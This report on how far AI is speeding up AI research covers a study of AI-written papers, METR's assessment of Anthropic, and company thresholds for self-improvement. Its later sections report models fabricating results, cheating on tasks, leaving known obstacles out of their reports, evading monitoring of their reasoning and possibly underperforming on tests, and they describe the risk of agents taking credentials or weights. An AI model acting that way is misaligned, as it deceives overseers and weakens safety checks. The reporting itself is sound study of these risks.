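| When the wall arrives | Horizon at that point | Total time to a 2,000-hour horizon |
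|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 2.3 years |
| After two years | 1,024 hours | 3 years |
| After one year | 128 hours | 5 years |
| Immediately | 16 hours | 7 years |

Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 12 if compute growth fell from fourfold a year to about 1.6-fold. If compute stopped growing altogether, their model implies that progress would keep slowing, because each new idea would be harder to find than the last and researchers would have no extra chips to help find it.

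A wall of this kind delays a takeoff but doesn't rule it out, because a horizon that keeps doubling at a steady rate eventually passes any fixed length. The threshold might also be lower. If a horizon of one month (167 hours) were enough, AI would need less than half a doubling after a wall at 128 hours, and the delay would be only a few months.

A wall would prevent the takeoff if the remaining gains added up to less than the distance to the threshold. Suppose the horizon doubles once in the year after the wall, then grows by half a doubling the next year, a quarter of a doubling the year after, and so on. These gains add up to two doublings, so a horizon of 128 hours would approach 512 hours and never reach a threshold of 2,000 hours. This could happen if compute stopped growing, software had little room left to improve, and nobody found a new method. Even then, someone could find a new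 method decades later and restart progress with far better chips.

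## Which parts of AI research AI systems can do today

The extent to which AI could drive a takeoff, or search for a new method if scaling stops working, depends on which parts of research it can do. As of 2026, AI agents can do most of the engineering, including writing code and running hundreds of experiments. They are much worse at judging which experiments would answer a question and at recognising that a project has failed.

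### A test on unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research ability ask a model to improve a fixed metric, such as the speed of a training run, and use a program to check the result. These tests leave out much of what researchers do. A few developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and one of three from the AI company Sakana passed the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. But a single acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

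Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same question, then graded what the agent wrote.

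One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for renting chips, its own virtual computer and full access to the web. It could hand work to subagents (other AI agents it starts), check its remaining budget at any time, and have several AI tools review its drafts.

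The researchers intervened three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

The graders clearly rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow, but they found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model only on the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly more broadly, although earlier work might have suggested it would.

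The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could get a borderline paper rejected, but they don't explain why AI reviewers, which saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same objections. The small sample of two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots, is a more serious limit. The study also couldn't include Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

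### Choosing questions and designing experiments

Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions, so their study can't show whether an agent would have found one worth asking. Company researchers rarely seem to delegate the choice of questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies the text written by the company's coding agents according to research phase. The amount of text grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Plans are much shorter than programs, so this measure probably understates AI's contribution to planning. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

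Once they had a question, the agents in the shadow evaluations were good at suggesting hypotheses. Both graders found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them badly. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours and some basic positive results from one, it dropped the other two. The agent working on tables rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, based mostly on small or artificial tests.

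An agent that gives up after one failed small test can discard a good idea. If the test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real improvement, an agent that runs it once will discard the improvement 70% of the time. Both agents also started with their most ambitious idea and moved to safer ones as each failed, so weak tests pushed them towards the least interesting option.

Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own review subagents never recommended acceptance, and they criticised the hand-picked data much as the human graders later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

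No program could have scored these design choices. An experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question because it is too small or uses the wrong data.

### Writing code and running experiments

The agents did far better at the engineering, setting up rented chips, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical failure themselves. In one case, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and repaired them. Before the study, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

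OpenAI's staff also report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research software. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

But success varies a lot even within engineering. OpenAI's follow-up report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that without help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

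OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report that the company published in November, covers tests of similar skills. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed it, OpenAI used five tests to assess whether its new model GPT-6.2 Astra could help improve AI:

| Test | What the model has to do | How a program could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Work out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed | Compare the answer with the known cause |
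| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip | Compare its output and speed with an existing version |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time | Time the training run |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task, with limited time and compute | Score the improved model on the task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine learning competition | Score its predictions on examples it hasn't seen |

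GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model that OpenAI rated "High" for self-improvement. Mowshowitz calls the gain on NanoGPT a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. He also notes that some scores fell, and he doesn't think the tests give a full picture unless OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

In all five tests, someone has already chosen the problem. The debugging test is the closest to everyday research because its failures come from OpenAI's own experiments, but even there the model is told that something went wrong. In the shadow evaluations, the worst experiments ran correctly and produced real numbers, and the agent had to notice that those numbers weren't enough to answer the question.

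### What happens when a program keeps score

When a program can score each attempt, agents can try many ideas without a person judging them, and they can do very well. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts this way. In one, agents optimised the training of small GPT-2-like models, and in another, they improved the software around an automated researcher.

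Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which were several copies of Claude, worked on a less routine problem. They looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using a weaker model as its teacher, which researchers study as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Each copy proposed a method, designed and ran an experiment, and analysed the results, while an evaluation server scored the trained model. In a limited comparison, the agents did better than human researchers had.

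When Anthropic's researchers then tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement, according to the news site gentic.news. The method may still have produced a real gain that was too small to reach significance. The agents had developed it on models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, where a program could score every experiment, but those scores didn't show whether the method would help a production model.

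The best evidence that an agent can recognize when its own score is misleading comes from A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, which describes a system that improved a 30-billion-parameter model without human direction. A-EVO Lab claims that the system detected that its measure of progress had become misleading and changed what it counted as evidence. The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't make this kind of correction. However, this evidence is the developer's own account of one task and one starting model. The system also had a public leaderboard as an outside check, which open-ended questions usually lack.

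### Interpreting and reporting results

The agents in the shadow evaluations were mostly honest about their data. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

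The agents made their worst mistakes when they drew conclusions. In one paper, the agent concluded that no signal from inside the table model could usefully detect unusual data, because the few it tried had failed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A program can rerun the code and confirm every number in such a paper without detecting that the conclusion doesn't follow from the results.

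*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found so much cheating that it couldn't reliably measure the model's time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible.

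This problem may not fade as models improve. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A research manager reading such a report might fund the next experiment without knowing that the last one had failed. If people have to check everything an agent reports, they lose some of the time it saved them.

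### Deciding when to stop or start over

Neither Opus 4.8 agent started its project over, even though its reviewers kept rejecting the paper. When the attempts to build a detector failed, the agent working on tables still had more than 100 hours left, but it changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that such a detector wouldn't work. The instructions partly encouraged this, because they required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing. But the agent could have given the question to a new subagent without any record of the failed attempts, and it rarely used subagents that way.

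Both agents also stopped with less than half of their model credits spent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly. The agents lost track of instructions as the days passed. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both final papers exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them from the conference.

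To check whether the earlier failures came from the model or the software around it, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset in which the relevant change had occurred naturally, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution.

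A fixed score makes it much easier to decide when to stop, since an agent can continue until the score stops rising. In an open-ended project, the researcher has to compare the current approach with ones nobody has tried.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as AI that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. This is compatible with the failed papers, because Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to define their own tasks.

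Human direction matters a great deal in this definition. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A one-line clarification and a complete change of plan both counted as an intervention. In October, agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks of this length without help.

As a rough calculation, suppose a three-day task consists of four pieces of about six hours each, and an agent has that 35% chance of completing each piece alone. It would complete all four only 1.5% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the true rate would be higher, but an intern of this kind would still usually need a supervisor to finish a three-day task.

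OpenAI can check some of these results automatically, but not all. For its September figures, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The success rates therefore mainly reflect performance on tasks where it is fairly clear what counts as success.

### Whether judgement will catch up

If AI systems' judgement lags behind their engineering, the people who make the research choices will set the pace, however fast the engineering gets. A company could let agents make those choices too, but bad choices waste compute. If people pick a useful project half the time and agents one time in ten, the agents will need five times as much experimental compute for each useful result.

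Similar gaps have closed before, which is one reason to expect this one to close. Engineering turned out to be the agents' strength, though most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had thought it would defeat them. More reasoning also helped. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and wrote papers so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the graders. In OpenAI's data, agents' unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. Another increase of that size would bring the rate to about 66% by May 2027.

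The argument that judgement is different is based on how AI systems learn. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, and nobody has a reliable way to automatically score whether a research question is worth asking. Rising success on well-defined tasks may therefore be weak evidence of better judgement. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to fix the weaknesses they had seen in the pilot runs by improving the software around the agent. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, which was much the same mistake it was supposed to fix.

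AI reviewers could provide the missing score, and a company could then train agents to write papers that the reviewers rate highly. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewers rejected the agents' papers and identified many of the right faults, so AI may already be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would help to show whether they can tell good research from bad.

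Progress in frontier AI may also depend less on this kind of judgement than academic research does. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-specified scores. If improving scores matters most, AI could speed up research considerably, at least for a while, even if its judgement stayed poor. People would still have to choose the scores and notice when a higher score no longer meant a better model.

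## How much AI has already sped up AI research

AI companies improve their models fastest on well-specified tasks, and there is now outside evidence that AI help adds to that speed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help was probably the main reason. The finding covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

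### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news article about the assessment. They held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal records. METR's list of these records, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes:

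- benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency
- the compute that Anthropic used for different kinds of training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- code output and spending on AI agents
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own test results. Three of these models finished training between July and October, and all three were better than any model available to the public. METR could put them on the same timeline as released models by using the date most employees got access. A timeline of public releases alone would have missed the latest part of the trend.

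METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions affected its evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

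Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### The benchmark evidence

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a METR comparison quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

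Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's result also depends on an assumption about how much the benchmark tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a new model solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and the previous one solved 60%. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability could explain the jump, but if they range from easy to very hard, the gain must be larger. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the assessment, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version of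 the analysis gave a figure of around two. This agreement makes the lowest estimates less of a concern, but versions that use the same scores and models can also share the same errors.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so part of its apparent acceleration was catching up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its progress look smaller compared with theirs. Tadepalli checked part of this with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

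METR also considered the redacted evidence in reaching its overall estimate of "around twice". Most but not all of the team agreed on the estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### How METR estimated AI's share

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Compute for experiments or for running Claude could still have contributed if it grew faster than before, and AI assistance itself depends on having enough chips to run the models.

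Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have sped up progress. According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that these factors may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. A single breakthrough would raise scores once, and then they would rise at the old rate again. A year of faster progress needs a continuing cause, and AI help is a good candidate because the models kept improving and researchers used them more.

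METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace doubled and the causes add together, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and the other factors alone to 1.2 times. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old rate, AI would have added only about a quarter of the old rate.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The public evidence for it is fairly weak. 80,000 Hours notes that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is only weak evidence.

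The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas now they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, even though they could see data that the public can't.

### Why staff estimates are so much higher

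In an informal Slack poll in October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji and estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and a gain in one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

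METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In a 2026 follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helped most. Self-reported speedups can therefore be far too high, but a randomised trial can also give too low a figure once people depend on the tools.

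Anthropic's data on code have similar problems. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware reports two further measures:

- On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- In a recurring test where each new model tries to speed up some training code, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

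Both are large improvements, though Anthropic reported them itself and nobody has audited them. The 52-fold result also depends on the starting point, since the gain would be much smaller for code that engineers had already optimised.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. Todd extrapolates that Claude could lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year.

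Claude could lead a quarter of all research work even though METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, because that quarter may include many routine projects. Anthropic's researchers did tell METR that they saw "signs of life" in more important areas.

A twelvefold increase in productivity and a doubled pace of progress could still both be roughly right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to the labour uplift it would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Better algorithms supply only part of AI progress, so she reasons that they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's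 share of it are both uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas.

Greenblatt's rule of thumb for converting labour uplift into research speed gives similar results. The table is based on the assumptions that AI adds no compute for experiments and that algorithms normally account for half of all progress. It does not include Cotra's adjustment for the easier ideas.

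| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate from code output, second quarter of 2026 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 | Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 7.4 | Needed for a doubling | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

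If Kwa's estimate was right in the spring and AI had doubled the pace of progress by October, labour uplift must have roughly tripled in a few months, which would be remarkable. Otherwise, either code output understated how much AI was helping or the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic even a fourfold uplift.

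### A steadier pace in public data

Public benchmark data don't show a comparable acceleration across the industry. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI score was rising by about 15 points a year. In a September 2026 data insight, it put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If the rate of progress at the frontier had doubled in late 2025, the second figure should have been noticeably higher.

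The two results are compatible if Anthropic was behind the leading models when it sped up, because a trailing company can double its own rate of improvement without making the industry's best score rise much faster. The public data also lag, and two of Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training too late to affect Epoch AI's estimate even if released at once. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the trend, but he argues that the internal models rule out that reading.

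OpenAI's data are also mixed. Naam read its September figures on real research tasks as roughly flat, but OpenAI's later estimates show agents succeeding without help much more often in October than in March. These figures measure what AI can do in research, not how quickly OpenAI's models are improving, so they neither confirm nor contradict a doubling at OpenAI.

Benchmarks can also miss progress. 80,000 Hours reports that METR observed little acceleration in AI's mathematics scores, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. Once a model solves nearly everything on a test, its score can hardly rise, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are getting closer to that point. AECI, however, may overstate gains in research judgement because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.

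Counting discoveries is one way to avoid these problems. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. These records don't depend on any company's benchmarks, but the counts can also rise because more people are looking for discoveries or because people have started to report smaller ones. Public records would also provide little evidence about Anthropic's internal research, much of which the company keeps secret.

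### A one-time gain or a growing one

Toby Ord proposes that much of the acceleration may be a one-off jump. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a sudden gain in ability. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once he adjusts for this jump.

Suppose an index used to rise 12 points a year and rose 24 in the latest year. The pace may have doubled, in which case the index would rise another 24 points the next year. Or the pace may have risen to 1.4 times the old rate, about 17 points a year, and a bigger training run added the other 7 points once. The index would then rise only about 17 points the next year.

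METR's finding on training compute doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at the same average rate and still increase in large steps, which could make one year look unusually good. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, found no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models. It also warned that Anthropic might be optimising for its own benchmarks, and that progress could slow again as compute returned to its trend.

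The stronger reply is that later models continued the faster trend. Brinsa reports that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but readers can't check the unpublished evidence.

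AI help could also produce a temporary acceleration without any jump in compute. Suppose returns to research are 1, and algorithmic efficiency and research effort both normally triple each year. AI then triples research effort overnight, and its help stays at that level from then on. Efficiency would grow as follows:

| | Growth in efficiency over the year |
|---|---|
| Before AI help | 3-fold |
| First year with AI help | 7-fold |
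| Second year | 3.6-fold |
| Third year | 3.2-fold |

After a one-time gain from AI, the faster research would soon use up the easier ideas, so most of the extra speed would disappear within a year. Algorithmic progress would run at 2.1 times its usual pace for the first six months, but only 1.4 times for the next six. A year of faster progress is therefore not enough to rule out a one-time gain. Whether progress slows during the year is more informative, and the newest models at Anthropic don't seem to show this kind of slowdown.

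Cotra also argues that AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain a faster pace. In the example, permanently doubling the pace of efficiency growth would mean gains of ninefold a year instead of threefold. With returns of 1, research effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. New staff and chips supply the usual threefold growth, so AI would have to triple effort again every year. If METR is right that progress has stayed twice as fast and that AI is the main cause, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

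Growing AI help still doesn't make the acceleration self-sustaining, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff. If those inputs keep growing as usual, the strength of the loop (the fraction of a gain that each round passes on) determines how far the pace rises:

| Loop strength | Pace after one round of feedback | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
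| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 3.3 times | 4.6 times | No limit |

A pace of about twice the old rate fits a loop of strength 0.5 that has almost settled, which would leave Anthropic with permanently faster progress as long as chips and staff kept growing. It also fits a loop of strength 1.1 after only one round, which would be the early stage of a self-sustaining acceleration. Ord's figure of 1.4 times corresponds to a settled loop with a strength of about 0.3. The strength of 0.6 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would eventually give a pace of 2.5 times the old rate, which is within METR's range.

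METR's public findings don't settle which of these is right. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the prediction that a shortage of chips would soon hold back automated research. But METR isn't confident in this result, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It also thinks the acceleration may be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months.

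Some forecasters have changed their views substantially. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now calls that forecast a serious mistake and says the assessment is a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation also implies superintelligence within a year, provided the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends mostly on that condition, which a loop that settled at twice the old pace would not meet.

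The next few models should help distinguish these cases. If Anthropic's pace stays near two while its chips and staff grow as usual, the loop is probably far too weak to sustain itself. If the pace climbs to three and then four without faster growth in those inputs, a self-sustaining loop becomes much more likely. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Quarterly figures for the pace of progress, staff growth and growth in each type of compute would be far more useful for this than another yearly average.

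## The thresholds AI companies have set and whether they have been crossed

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which is roughly the speed-up METR estimated. In November 2026, the company determined that it had reached this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The same month, OpenAI released its first model rated "High" for self-improvement, a level that requires far less acceleration than Anthropic's threshold.

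### What each threshold measures

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist or lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models.

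Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also offers two routes to its threshold for AI research. One is AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
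- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

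Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years of progress in one year would mean an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, or three times as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for acceleration and one for automation. AI reaches the acceleration level if it makes AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast). It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

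| Threshold | Unit | Baseline | Evidence required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" (2025 version) | Labour: one assistant per researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | The model's help is worth that much | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI "Critical" (2025 version) | Research ability, or time per model generation | Progress in 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or several months at five times the pace | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
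| Anthropic, replacement of staff (2026 version) | The company's whole research staff | Cost of those staff | AI could do all their work within the cost limit | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports |
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" (2026 version) | Pace of all AI progress | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate without significant AI help | An observed or expected doubling, plausibly due to automation | The same as for replacement of staff |
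| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025 version) | Pace of AI progress | 2020–2024 | AI help has made progress substantially faster, or could | Stronger security for model weights |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025 version) | A whole research team | Cost of a human team | AI can do all the team's work | Stronger security for model weights |

A company could be well past OpenAI's "High" threshold and still be far from "Critical". One human-level assistant for every researcher would at most double research labour. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, AI progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast, assuming that compute for experiments is fixed and algorithms supply half of all progress. Under the same assumptions, doubling the pace would take about 7.4 times as much research labour, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" definition would take more than 50 times as much.

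### OpenAI's "High" ruling

OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. OpenAI called Astra the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met the threshold earlier.

OpenAI's definition concerns how much a model adds to a researcher's work, but its five published tests measure whether the model can solve set engineering problems. The ruling therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much those skills would add to a research team's work. OpenAI's experience of using the model internally, which Mowshowitz considers a necessary complement to the tests, is probably the better evidence for a threshold about assistants, but outsiders can't check it.

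OpenAI describes two main dangers from a model at this level. The first is that the model corrupts research that people later rely on, for example by altering test results, generating unsuitable training data or describing experiments misleadingly. Such corruption could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm but could, if undetected, weaken the safety measures for future models. The second is that a research agent obtains credentials or model weights and operates without authorisation.

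OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment around internal training and evaluation. Mowshowitz doubts that these measures would be enough when it mattered most. He points to OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on some of the biology tests, though weak scores can have other causes. If a model held back on tests of AI research ability, a company could wrongly conclude that the model had not reached a threshold.

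### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument, found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

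METR's main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are measurements that change before faster progress shows up in finished models.

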